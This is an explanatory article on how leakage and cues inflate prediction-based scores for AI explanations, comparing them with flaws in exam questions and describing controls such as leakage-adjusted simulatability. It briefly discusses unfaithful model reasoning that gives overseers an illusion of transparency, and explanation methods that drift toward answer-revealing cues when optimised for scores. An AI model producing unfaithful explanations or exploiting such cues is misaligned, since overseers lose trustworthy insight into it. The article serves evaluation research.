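# Leakage and cueing in explanation-based evaluations of AI

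## What an explanation test measures and how a cue spoils it

An AI model produces its output through a very large number of arithmetical steps, and a reader cannot see from those steps why the model gave one answer and not another. Researchers have built many methods for explaining a model's behaviour in terms a person can follow. One common way to score and compare these methods is a prediction test. A model produces an output, a method supplies an explanation, and a person or a second AI model uses the explanation to predict what the first model does. The more the explanation improves the predictions, the higher it scores.

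The *target model* is the model whose behaviour needs explaining, and the *simulator* is the human or machine that tries to predict its outputs. *Simulatability* is how well a simulator can predict those outputs. An *item* is one question in the test, with whatever material the simulator sees alongside it.

In an invented example, a bank uses a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "reject". One application lists a modest income, some debt and three late payments in the past year. The classifier rejects it with the explanation "I rejected this because it should be rejected". A simulator asked to name the decision from the application and this explanation will be right every time, even though the explanation reveals nothing about how the classifier decides.

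American lenders may not give a real applicant an inadequate answer like this. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal that accurately describe the factors they actually considered. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough.

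### Where the test comes from

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two tasks of this kind in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). In *forward simulation*, a person receives an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also receives the output and must work out how to change the input to get a different output. Later researchers usually change the input themselves and ask what the model would do with it.

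Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, treat both tasks as tests of simulatability. The word has an older, stricter sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), where a model is simulatable if a person could use its input and parameters to work through every calculation in reasonable time. A short decision tree might meet this standard, but a large language model never could. Explanation tests need only the looser, predictive sense.

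Four kinds of explanation now go through tests of this general type:

- Written reasons, or *rationales*, are free-form text that justifies an output, as in the loan example, and nowadays a language model usually writes them.
- Highlighted input, or *attribution*, gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output, so that the late payments might stand out in dark red and the income in pale pink.
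- Descriptions of neurons and features put names to a model's internal parts: a person or a model examines the inputs on which one neuron, or one direction in the model's internal activity, is most active and notes what they have in common, a procedure that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) outlines.
- Text read out of *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes between input and output, is prose that a second model writes from those numbers, as in the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced.

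### Why prediction stands in for the true cause

Most people want an explanation to be *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually drives the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation sounds to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. "Three late payments" is a plausible reason for refusing a loan, but an unfaithful one if the classifier relied on the applicant's postcode. The official commentary on the American lending rule covers reasons that are faithful but implausible. A lender whose scoring system marked an applicant down for the age of a car must disclose that, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with credit.

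Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would This Change Your Answer?* that faithfulness is hard to measure because the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown, so there is nothing to compare the explanation with. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful does not help either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

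But a prediction is easy to check by running the model. Karvonen and colleagues report that Gemma-3-27B, a Google language model, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. If so, neutral names should remove it. With the names "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

The training of natural language autoencoders uses the same reasoning. Nobody knows what a given activation encodes, so the developers have another copy of the model rebuild the activation from its text description alone. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

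Researchers disagree about how much a good prediction score proves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) start from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they use the improvement in prediction to measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against a similar inference, arguing that an explanation that helps people do better at a task is not thereby shown to be faithful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) more modestly treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness.

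The loan example supports the modest reading. Suppose the classifier bases its decisions on postcode, and people in certain postcodes pay late more often. An explanation that cites late payments will predict most of the classifier's decisions but be wrong about their cause. A good score is evidence that the explanation contains usable information about behaviour, but weaker evidence about what produced that behaviour. If the simulator never used the information, the score is not evidence of either.

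These scores matter because people use explanations to oversee AI systems. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people want explanations when they cannot fully specify what they require of a system. A bank may want a "fair" classifier but be unable to list every form of unfairness, so its staff examine the classifier's reasons instead. Developers of large AI models are in a similar position with safety. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it warns that the texts can be wrong and says its researchers try to corroborate them by other means. Mayne and colleagues say that oversight based on a model's stated reasoning becomes an "illusion of transparency" if that reasoning is systematically unfaithful. A spoiled test contributes to this illusion by giving high scores to methods that provide an overseer with no information.

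### Three routes to a correct prediction

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, pointed out that raw accuracy doesn't distinguish between different ways of reaching the right answer. A simulator can guess the output from the input, read it off the explanation, or work it out from what the explanation conveys about the model. The test is meant to measure the last of these.

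**Guessing from the input.** Anyone shown a loan application with no income and a string of defaults will predict a rejection, with or without an explanation. The usual remedy is to measure an *input-only baseline*, the simulator's accuracy when it sees everything except the explanation, and subtract it from the accuracy with the explanation. The difference is the *simulatability gain*. If a simulator correctly predicts 80 of 100 loan decisions from the applications alone and 85 with explanations, the gain is 5 percentage points.

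A second precaution is to choose items so that the target model is wrong on half of them. Hase and Bansal did this so that their participants could not succeed by giving the true answer in place of the model's. Even with this precaution, simulators can score well without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) balanced their items in the same way and used language models as simulators. The simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets when given only the task description, the class names and the text to classify. Always giving the true answer would have scored 0.5, so a simulator that reaches 0.7 must also match the target model on at least 40% of its mistakes (0.2 of the remaining 0.5), presumably because the two models misclassify the same texts.

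When simulators can do this much unaided, the quality of the explanation has little effect on the score. In one of the team's tasks, the target model sorted short biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, and each explanation method supplied a list of words for each class. One method's list for "dentist" began "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" and another's began "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", yet both methods had the same average score on this task, 0.712. Explanations made a clearer difference on a harder task with easily confused emotions such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse on their own. Poché and colleagues do not conclude that simulators ignore explanations, and they tested only fairly small models, of up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning. Larger simulators may behave differently, though a more capable model may also be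 better at solving the task directly.

With an explanation like "I rejected this because it should be rejected", the simulator can read the answer off the explanation. Comparing its score with the input-only baseline doesn't correct for this and makes the explanation look better than it is. The simulator that got 80 out of 100 without the explanation now gets all 100, and that 20-point gain is the largest possible.

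Forward simulation in its original form is highly vulnerable to leakage. Hase and Bansal note that many explanation methods routinely reveal the model's output. LIME, a popular attribution method, includes the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal also found three earlier studies that had used the same cases for explaining and testing, and they used separate cases in their own study.

In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a bare statement of the answer scores as an explanation. The task was to predict the correct answers, rather than a target model's outputs, to true-or-false questions that require several steps of common-sense reasoning. On one of the older metrics they examined, which is in effect a simulatability gain, the relevant facts listed by human annotators scored 0.138, while the sentence "The answer is True" (or its counterpart for false) scored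 0.406. The facts and the sentence together also scored 0.406, so the metric did not distinguish an answer given with reasons from an answer given alone.

An explanation that gives away the answer can still be a good one. "I rejected this because of three late payments in one year" reveals the decision as surely as the circular version does, but it is much more informative. Hase and colleagues estimated that the answer could be predicted from the explanation alone for about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. They treat leakage as a measurement problem, and their leakage-adjusted score averages the gain on explanations that give the answer away with the gain on those that do not.

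**Using the explanation's content.** Suppose the explanation reads "The classifier turns down anyone with more than two late payments in a year". The simulator has to count the late payments on the application and apply the rule, so it needs both the application and the explanation to work out the decision.

There is evidence that real explanations sometimes work like this. Mayne and colleagues gave simulators a target model's explanation of one case, then asked about another that differed in one or two details, so the decision in the explanation did not determine the answer. Across 18 target models, the explanations raised the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. These gains are modest, but they are much harder to attribute to copying than a large gain on the original case would be.

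### Leakage and cueing

A *cue* is any feature of an item that lets the simulator get the answer without using the skill or information being tested. *Leakage* is a form of cueing in which the explanation contains the answer, so the simulator does not need to use the explanation's reasoning. Other forms of cueing can occur even when the explanation does not leak the answer.

A simulator can do well on the loan test without following the explanation's reasoning. If 90 of the 100 test applications are rejections, a simulator that always answers "reject" gets 90 right. If the bank's software writes a paragraph for each rejection and a single line for each approval, the simulator can tell them apart by length. If the answer options are "approve" and "reject for late payments", and the explanation mentions late payments, the simulator can choose the correct option by matching the words.

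Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a case in which the explanation's appearance is the cue. A system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words played no part in the model's reasoning.

The distinction matters because the faults need different repairs. Deleting "I rejected this" from an explanation removes a leak, but the sample is still lopsided and the explanation's length can still reveal the answer. Repairing one fault can also make another worse. Some researchers hide the class names to stop simulators from solving the task directly. In the loan test, "approve" and "reject" would become "Class_0" and "Class_1", and the simulator would have to learn from explained examples which was which. Poché and colleagues tried this with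 a dummy explanation that only named the predicted class, like attaching the word "rejected" to Class_1. It contained no information about how the target model worked, yet it outscored every genuine concept-based method they tested. They add that removing the class names from the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a description can reveal the same thing.

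## Item flaws known from educational testing and their counterparts in explanation tests

Exam writers have tried for decades to keep cues out of their questions. A student who knows no chemistry can still gain marks on a badly written chemistry paper by noticing which options look right. Educational researchers call this skill *test-wiseness*. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as a person's "capacity to utilize the characteristics and formats of the test" or of the testing situation to get a high score (quoted in *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness*).

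Students differ in test-wiseness, just as they differ in subject knowledge. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes two 24-item tests of this skill, which reward tricks such as choosing the longest option or finding the answer in another question. The 39 entering medical students who took both tests averaged about 65%, and those who did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.68).

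If a chemistry exam contains cues, part of the difference between two students' marks reflects test-wiseness. Such differences are called *construct-irrelevant variance*, where the "construct" is what the test is meant to measure. Messick (1995) made this a central idea in the theory of test validity. In an explanation test, the construct is the information that the explanation gives about the target model, and the simulator's test-wiseness is one source of construct-irrelevant variance.

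### Rules for writing exam questions

A multiple-choice item has a *stem*, which asks the question, a correct option called the *key*, and wrong options called *distractors*. In 1989 Haladyna and Downing published 43 rules for writing such items. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules* lists them all. Most are about content or style (base each item on a learning objective, avoid humour), but about ten are about cues. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) gives a shorter list of 31 guidelines, checked against 27 textbooks and 27 studies and reviews.

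Teachers often break the rules for writing test questions. Rush, Rankin and White (2016) examined 1,925 questions that teachers at a veterinary school had set for third-year students and found only 28.8% free of flaws (*The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*).

The sample items below ask about invented things, so studying would not help anyone answer them. A test-wise reader can still find the intended answer.

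- The key is conspicuously long: "Why do engineers fit a dorvane to a pump? (a) To cool it. (b) To clean it. (c) To keep the pressure steady when the flow through the inlet drops. (d) To quieten it." Writers add detail to the correct option so that nobody can dispute it, and the detail makes (c) stand out. Rush and colleagues found this flaw in 20.6% of the multiple-choice items.
- The stem and the key share a word: "Which disease does the harrow tick carry? (a) Lind's palsy (b) Harrow fever (c) Grey cough." Moore, in *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design*, ran an automatic flaw detector on 653 retired questions from the United States medical licensing exam, and it flagged repeated words in 14.2% of them.
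- Absolute terms mark the wrong options: "Which of these is true of ospel glass? (a) It never cracks. (b) It always bends in sunlight. (c) It can turn cloudy with age." Students learn that a single exception would make (a) or (b) false.
- Only one option fits the grammar: "People call a young velk an: (a) pup (b) imlet (c) calf (d) kit."
- The distractors are absurd: "What do bell-makers cast tarn bells from? (a) Bronze (b) Butter (c) Smoke (d) Gossip." Writers who have run out of plausible wrong answers add implausible ones to fill the space. Rush and colleagues counted these in 22.9% of items.
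- The correct answers favour one position. If the answers to the first six questions are c, b, c, c, d and c, a student who is stuck on the seventh may as well choose c. Rush and colleagues cite earlier findings that inexperienced writers overuse C and neglect A and E, though the veterinary teachers showed no such habit.
- One item answers another: "Question 4: In what year did the Corrin dam fail?" and "Question 11: Who rebuilt the Corrin dam after it failed in 1931?"

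### How much the flaws change scores

Flaws are common in medical exams too. Moore cites studies that found them in 36 to 65% of the questions they examined. Flawed questions are often harder than standard ones, so not every flaw is a cue. On four basic-science exams for first- and second-year medical students, flawed questions were 0 to 15 percentage points harder than standard questions on the same material. Of the students, 53% passed on the standard questions and 47% on the flawed ones.

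Many item flaws confuse students instead of helping them. A rambling stem, a double negative or a vague word such as "often" can make a well-prepared student lose the mark. *Technical flaws in multiple-choice questions in the access exam to medical specialties*, a paper on the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training, has a checklist that separates the two kinds, with nine entries under test-wiseness and ten under irrelevant difficulty. Some flaws don't fit clearly into one kind. The Spanish checklist lists "all of the above" under irrelevant difficulty, but Rush and colleagues count it as a giveaway because a student who recognises two correct options can infer that the rest are correct too.

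Averaging over all flaws can hide their individual effects. If one flaw raises the score on an item by 10 points and another lowers it by 10, their average effect is zero. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, avoided this by testing ten flaws separately. They wrote a flawed and a sound version of each question, with the same content, and gave 263 medical students a mock exam in which each student saw only one version.

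Pham and colleagues expected four of the flaws to give answers away, and three did. A conspicuously long correct answer raised the average score from 61.9% to 66.2%, implausible distractors raised it from 47.0% to 51.5%, and clues from medical terms named after people raised it from 63.0% to 71.3%. They expected other flaws to make questions harder. Moving the main idea from the stem into the options did, lowering the average from 64.0% to 50.8%, but negative phrasing raised it from 50.3% to 60.7%, perhaps because the one false statement was too obvious. Only four of their ten predictions held, and they concluded that the effects of flaws are unpredictable. But each flaw was tested on about ten pairs of questions, so a few odd questions could explain a surprising result, and the predictions about cues held more often than the others.

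Moore looked for the same split in response times, using 1,230 questions from the medical licensing exam, a primary-school mathematics platform in China and a university database course in Australia. Of the 19 flaws, five give cues, six confuse, and eight change the structure of the question with no predictable result. Students took 14 to 29% longer on questions with confusing flaws. Cues had no significant effect on response time, although Moore had expected them to speed students up. Perhaps the software flags wording patterns that students don't notice under time pressure, or perhaps cues help students guess correctly but not faster.

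Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, studied 691 questions on a revision website for dental students. They found almost no correlation (−0.066) between how much the correct option differed in length from the other options and how well the question separated stronger students from weaker ones. This is weak evidence that length cues are harmless. Only 76 students took part, and when Vij and colleagues split them into random halves, the results for how well each question separated students had a correlation of only 0.15 between the halves. This measure can also miss a cue that every student uses, because such a cue would make the question easier for everyone.

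Based on this work, anyone auditing an explanation test should count confusing and cueing faults separately, because a test with many of both may still produce an ordinary average score. Also, finding a cue does not show that the simulator uses it.

### Answering without the passage

One way to check whether a test measures what it should is to remove the material that test-takers should need and see how far their scores fall. This check suits reading-comprehension tests, because a question that students can answer without the passage is a poor test of reading. By the 1970s researchers had devised several indices of how much a question depends on its passage. *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items* used three of them, including one by Tuinman, to rank the 60 questions of a standardised test that 71 fifth-grade pupils had attempted without the passages.

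The best-known dispute concerns the SAT, the American college-admission test. For *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (1990), Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues gave undergraduates SAT reading questions without the passages, and the students scored well above chance. Students with higher SAT verbal scores did better, and questions that were hard with the passage tended to be hard without it. The researchers concluded that the SAT reading task measures, to a substantial degree, something other than reading comprehension.

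Freedle and Kostin disagreed. They compared 46 features of the passages with 19 features of the questions and found that the passage features explained much more of the variation in difficulty, according to the summary in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from Katz's group. Their later paper, *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test* (1996), showed that students guess better when they see more questions about the same missing passage, because they pool information across the questions. This fits what students told Powers and Wilson (1993), who asked them how they had coped without the passages for *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*. The most common strategies were choosing answers consistent with the other questions and reconstructing the passage's theme from the whole set, and these also worked better than other strategies.

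The two sides disagree partly about what counts as reading. A student who infers from eight questions that the missing passage describes a whaling voyage has shown some skill at making sense of text. Freedle and Kostin argue that students who have the passage look for a coherent theme in much the same way, and they think the test is probably valid.

Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 high-school juniors in the Powers and Wilson study, who answered without the passages, beat chance but did worse than 10,000 students who had them, by as much as 21 percentage points on some questions. Yet *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, a later study of the redesigned test, classed more than 60% of the test's items as flawed.

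Running such checks on students is slow and costly. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* instead uses language models to answer 79 questions without the reading passages. The questions come from PIRLS, an international study of children's reading. The paper recommends the check as a routine step in test development.

AI researchers use the same method on their own tests. In *natural language inference*, a model reads a premise such as "A man is playing a guitar in the park" and must decide whether a hypothesis such as "Nobody is making music" follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A *hypothesis-only baseline* is the score of a model that never sees the premise. If the people who wrote the contradictions often used words like "nobody" and "never", such a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees them. Poliak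 and colleagues used such baselines in 2018, and later researchers applied the idea to multiple-choice questions.

### Answering from the options alone

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four language models the answer options from three standard benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, by LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. People had written the correct continuations and a model had written the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have been enough to tell them apart.

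A model that can answer multiple-choice items from the options alone may still use the question when it has one. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) assembled 820 questions to detect models that rely on the options. None of the 12 models they tested appeared to do so when it also saw the question.

A simulator that hasn't been trained to find cues can miss them, so an untrained baseline can understate how much the options reveal about the correct answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each, the model scored 23% before this training and 41% after it, compared with 10% for random guessing.

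Chandak and colleagues also found that repairs can fail. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, originally had four options per question, and picking the odd one out often gave the answer. Its developers replaced it with a two-option version, but the trained model still scored 83% on that version without seeing the questions. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, was supposed to have weaker cues, but the trained model scored 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

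*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 more recent models that reason in writing before they answer. On ARC, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, GPT-5 answered 55.7% of the questions correctly from the options alone. The written reasoning showed some crude tricks. One question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and its options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong.

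More often the models guessed at the missing question, much as Powers and Wilson's students had done. On ARC, the guess matched the real question 83% of the time when the model then chose the right option, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success from the options alone does not always mean the test is flawed.

This conclusion assumes that the written reasoning is a fair guide to how the models chose. As one check, Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5 predict each model's answer from its reasoning, which it did with over 90% accuracy. This check is itself an explanation test and is open to leakage, because reasoning that ends by naming an option would pass whether or not the earlier steps influenced the choice.

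The follow-up study *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) counted an item as having a shortcut only if models answered it correctly from the options alone and failed to infer the question. This criterion cut the share of suspect items in TruthfulQA from 83% to 6%. The result is compatible with the high scores of Chandak and colleagues' model, since a classifier trained on thousands of options can pick up regularities that never appear in the reasoning of a model without that training.

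*BenchMarker* also applied a 19-rule checklist from education to 12 AI benchmarks. Models tended to score lower on items that broke two or more of the rules, which fits the finding that confusing flaws make exams harder. Repairs often introduced new flaws. MMLU-Pro made an older test harder by having a language model write extra distractors, and the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the keyed answer is "zero", but one of the new distractors is "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues asked three language models to correct the flaws in TruthfulQA items, between 56% and 68% of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

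### Counterparts in explanation tests

Most of the rules Haladyna and Downing wrote for classroom tests have a counterpart in explanation tests. So do the two methods of withholding part of a test item. The input-only baseline withholds the explanation, as the SAT studies withheld the passage. The *explanation-only check* withholds the input, much as the options-only studies withheld the question.

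Two other controls replace the explanation with a different one. In a *shuffled-explanation control*, each item gets an explanation written for another item. If the score does not drop, the simulator was not using anything in the explanation specific to the item. In a *swapped-explanation control*, each item gets another model's explanation of the same answer. If the score is just as high, the original explanation gave the simulator no information specific to the target model.

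| Flaw in an exam | Counterpart in an explanation test | How it shows | Control that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stem and the key share a word | The explanation states the output or a synonym for it | The simulator names the output without seeing the input | Explanation-only check |
| The key is the longest option | Explanations of one output are longer or have a different layout | Length alone predicts the output | Explanation-only check with the words masked |
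| Absolute terms mark the wrong options | A stock phrase such as "insufficient evidence" goes with one label | A simple classifier trained on the explanations predicts the label | Explanation-only check with a trained simulator |
| Only one option fits the grammar | Only one answer option fits the explanation's wording | The simulator chooses correctly from the explanation and options alone | Explanation-only check, then uniform wording for the options |
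| Absurd distractors | Easy negatives: a neuron description has to tell matching texts only from unrelated ones | A vague description scores as well as a precise one | Near-miss negatives |
| The key favours one position | Unbalanced answers: the target model gives the same output on most items | Always giving that output scores well | Constant-answer baseline and balanced sampling |
| One item answers another | The explained input and the tested input nearly coincide | The simulator repeats the output it has already seen | A baseline with the explained case but no explanation |
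| The writer, who knows the key, makes it stand out | People or models who know the result write the test questions | The simulator answers from the question's wording | Input-only baseline, and writers who do not know the result |
| Students can answer without the passage | The simulator can do the target model's task itself | The score is high before any explanation appears | Input-only baseline |
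| The layout of the options gives away the key | *Encoding*: the choice or pattern of highlighted words carries the answer, whatever the words mean | The simulator predicts the output from the positions of the highlights | Explanation-only check with the highlighted words masked |
| General knowledge is enough to answer | A text description of a model's activations repeats what the input already says | Another model's description works equally well | Swapped-explanation control and input-only baseline |
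| Confusing wording | An accurate explanation in unclear prose | The simulator does no better, or even worse, with the explanation | The same explanation in plainer words |

A test can fail to distinguish a precise description from a broader one, and this fault can be hard to notice. Suppose someone describes a neuron as responding to "text about wine", and the test asks a simulator to use that description to tell passages that activate the neuron from passages that do not. If the non-activating passages are all tax law and football reports, "text about food and drink" will score as well as "text about wine". Adding non-activating passages about beer and cheese would separate the two descriptions.

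The second concerns test inputs that are nearly identical to the one explained. In the loan example, the bank's classifier might reject an applicant with an income of £20,000, and the test might then ask about an applicant who differs only in earning £20,100. The simulator will do well by repeating "reject", so even a useless explanation will seem to have helped. The remedy is to measure how well the simulator predicts when it is given the first application and its outcome but not the explanation.

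The third arises when people write *counterfactual questions*, which are questions about a changed input. A writer who already knows that the classifier would now approve the loan may describe an applicant with "no debt at all and a spotless record", while one who expects no change might write "slightly less debt". The phrasing unintentionally reveals the result.

The controls can mislead too. If the shuffled control replaces an explanation that includes "I rejected this" with one that includes "I approved this", the simulator will probably get the item wrong. The score then drops sharply, which makes the original explanation look specific and valuable even though it contained only the answer. Shuffling only among items with the same output avoids this problem. A rejected application then receives the explanation for a different rejected application, so any drop in the score must come from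 details other than the decision.

An input-only baseline that uses an untrained simulator may also be too low, as Chandak and colleagues' 23% was. This underestimate matters most when the simulator sees many explained examples during the test, since it may then learn the cues that the baseline missed.

### Where the analogy breaks down

An exam writer can shorten a correct option that is too long without changing what the student knows. But an explanation is both part of what the simulator sees and the thing being evaluated, so editing it to remove a cue changes what the test grades. For example, deleting "I rejected this" from "I rejected this because of three late payments in one year" leaves a reason that still points to rejection, and deleting the late payments as well leaves nothing to grade.

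Discarding faulty cases is also riskier in explanation tests than in exams. An exam board can drop a flawed question and mark students on the rest. If 40 of 100 explanations state the answer and the evaluator drops them, the score covers only the other 60, which may be a different kind of case. For example, explanations might state the decision when a case is clear-cut but use hedged language when it is close, so dropping them would leave mostly close cases.

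Explanation tests also lack a defense that was available in the dispute over the SAT. Freedle and Kostin could argue that a student who reconstructs a missing passage is showing a skill related to reading, and Balepur and colleagues make a similar case for models that infer a missing question. Both arguments depend on the test grading the test-taker. An explanation test is meant to grade the explanation, so the simulator's skill is not evidence that the explanation is good.

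Teachers and developers also have different incentives. Teachers who give away an answer usually do so by accident and have good reason to avoid it. But if developers train an explanation method to raise the simulator's score, or pick the best-scoring of several methods, they reward any cue that helps the simulator guess the answer. Stock phrases and highlights that reveal the answer can then become more common with each round of improvement, even if nobody intends it.

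## Scoring a written explanation that may state the answer

The right way to correct a score for leakage depends on whether stating the answer is a fault in the explanation or only makes the explanation harder to measure.

### Is stating the answer a fault?

Hase and colleagues treat leakage as an obstacle to scoring. They estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions, leak the answer, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. Crowd workers also tended to rate leaking explanations higher. Because a score that penalized leaking would penalize most of the explanations people write, the team leaves the leaks in and corrects for them in its calculations.

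Jiang and colleagues, who developed the RORA score, argue that an explanation has to support the answer through some mechanism, such as a set of premises and the steps that lead from them to the answer. "The answer is True" makes a simulator more confident but supplies no mechanism, so they want a score that ignores it. Adding that sentence to a good explanation should barely change the score, and the sentence alone should score well below a real explanation.

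Both teams would accept that merely restating the answer explains nothing, and that a good explanation may still restate it. They disagree about words that both reveal the answer and explain it, like "three late payments" in the loan example. Hase and colleagues would keep these words and compare the explanation with others that leak. RORA requires someone or something to classify the late payments as either leak or reason, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the two are usually "deeply entangled" in ordinary language.

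### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues call their score *leakage-adjusted simulatability* (LAS). For each item, the simulator predicts the target model's output three times: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. Each prediction counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Subtract the input-only result from the result with both. An item scores 1 if the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it did the reverse, and 0 if it made no difference.
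2. Sort the items by the explanation-only result. If the simulator was right, the item goes into the "leaking" group, and otherwise into the "non-leaking" group.
3. Average the item scores within each group.
4. Average the two group results, giving each the same weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

The steps are meant to isolate what the content of the explanation contributes. Step 1 removes what the simulator could predict from the input alone. All items in a group have the same leakage status, so differences in that status cannot produce the gain. Weighting the groups equally keeps the larger one, usually the leaking one, from dominating the result.

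Suppose a test has 100 items, and 90 of the explanations leak.

| Group | Items | Right with explanation | Right without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 88 | 70 | +20 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 4 | 6 | −20 points |
| All items | 100 | 92 | 76 | +16 points |

The explanations raised the simulator's accuracy by 20 points when they gave the answer away and lowered it by 20 points when they did not. LAS is the average of these two effects, which is 0, even though the raw gain is 16 points.

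The original simulator was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict the target model's outputs, randomly hiding the input or the explanation so that it learned to predict from the input, the explanation, or both. Without this random hiding, the simulator relied so heavily on explanations that, given only the input, it did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. The baseline would then have been too low, and every explanation would have looked more helpful than it was.

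The team compared human explanations with those from four model designs. A *reasoning* model writes its explanation from the input alone, while a *rationalising* model writes one for a given answer. In the *serial* designs, the explanation feeds into the step that chooses the answer. In the *multi-task* designs, one model learns to answer and explain together. The table gives LAS in percentage points with its 95% margin of error, and the simulator's accuracy when it has both the input and the explanation.

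| Source of explanations | LAS, inference | Accuracy, inference | LAS, common sense | Accuracy, common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
| Multi-task, reasoning | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |
| Multi-task, rationalising | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 100.0% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| Serial, reasoning | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| Serial, rationalising | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |

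The adjustment changes the ranking. On the common-sense questions, explanations from the multi-task rationalising model led to higher accuracy than any others, including the human ones, but had an LAS slightly below zero. The serial rationalising model came closest to the human score. The multi-task reasoning model did badly because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

### How well the simulator stands in for a person

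Three of the authors checked T5's judgments by doing the simulator's task themselves on 600 items, which took 1,800 predictions. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for whether an explanation leaked and 0.29 for the item scores (1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation).

Most disagreements over leakage involved explanations that leaked the answer to the authors but not to T5. T5 put 214 items in the non-leaking group, which determines half of the LAS score, but the authors could name the answer from the explanation alone in 87 of them (41%). The item scores also differed. T5 did better with the explanation on 159 items, but the authors did better on only 50 of those. On most of the others, the explanation made no difference to the authors, often because they could already predict the answer from the input.

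LAS also varied between training runs. Three runs with different random starting points gave the multi-task rationalising model scores of −1.3, 0.3 and 6.3 on the common-sense questions. The score depends on the simulator as well as the explanations. When RoBERTa-Large, another language model, replaced T5 as the simulator, the LAS of the same human explanations for inference fell from 4.3 to −1.1, and the two margins of error do not overlap.

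### Training explanations not to leak

Hase and colleagues also tried to train explanations that help without stating the answer. They trained the explaining model alongside a simulator and rewarded explanations that the simulator could use only in combination with the input. In the simpler of their two versions, the reward was

0.8 × p(output | input and explanation) − 0.2 × p(output | explanation alone)

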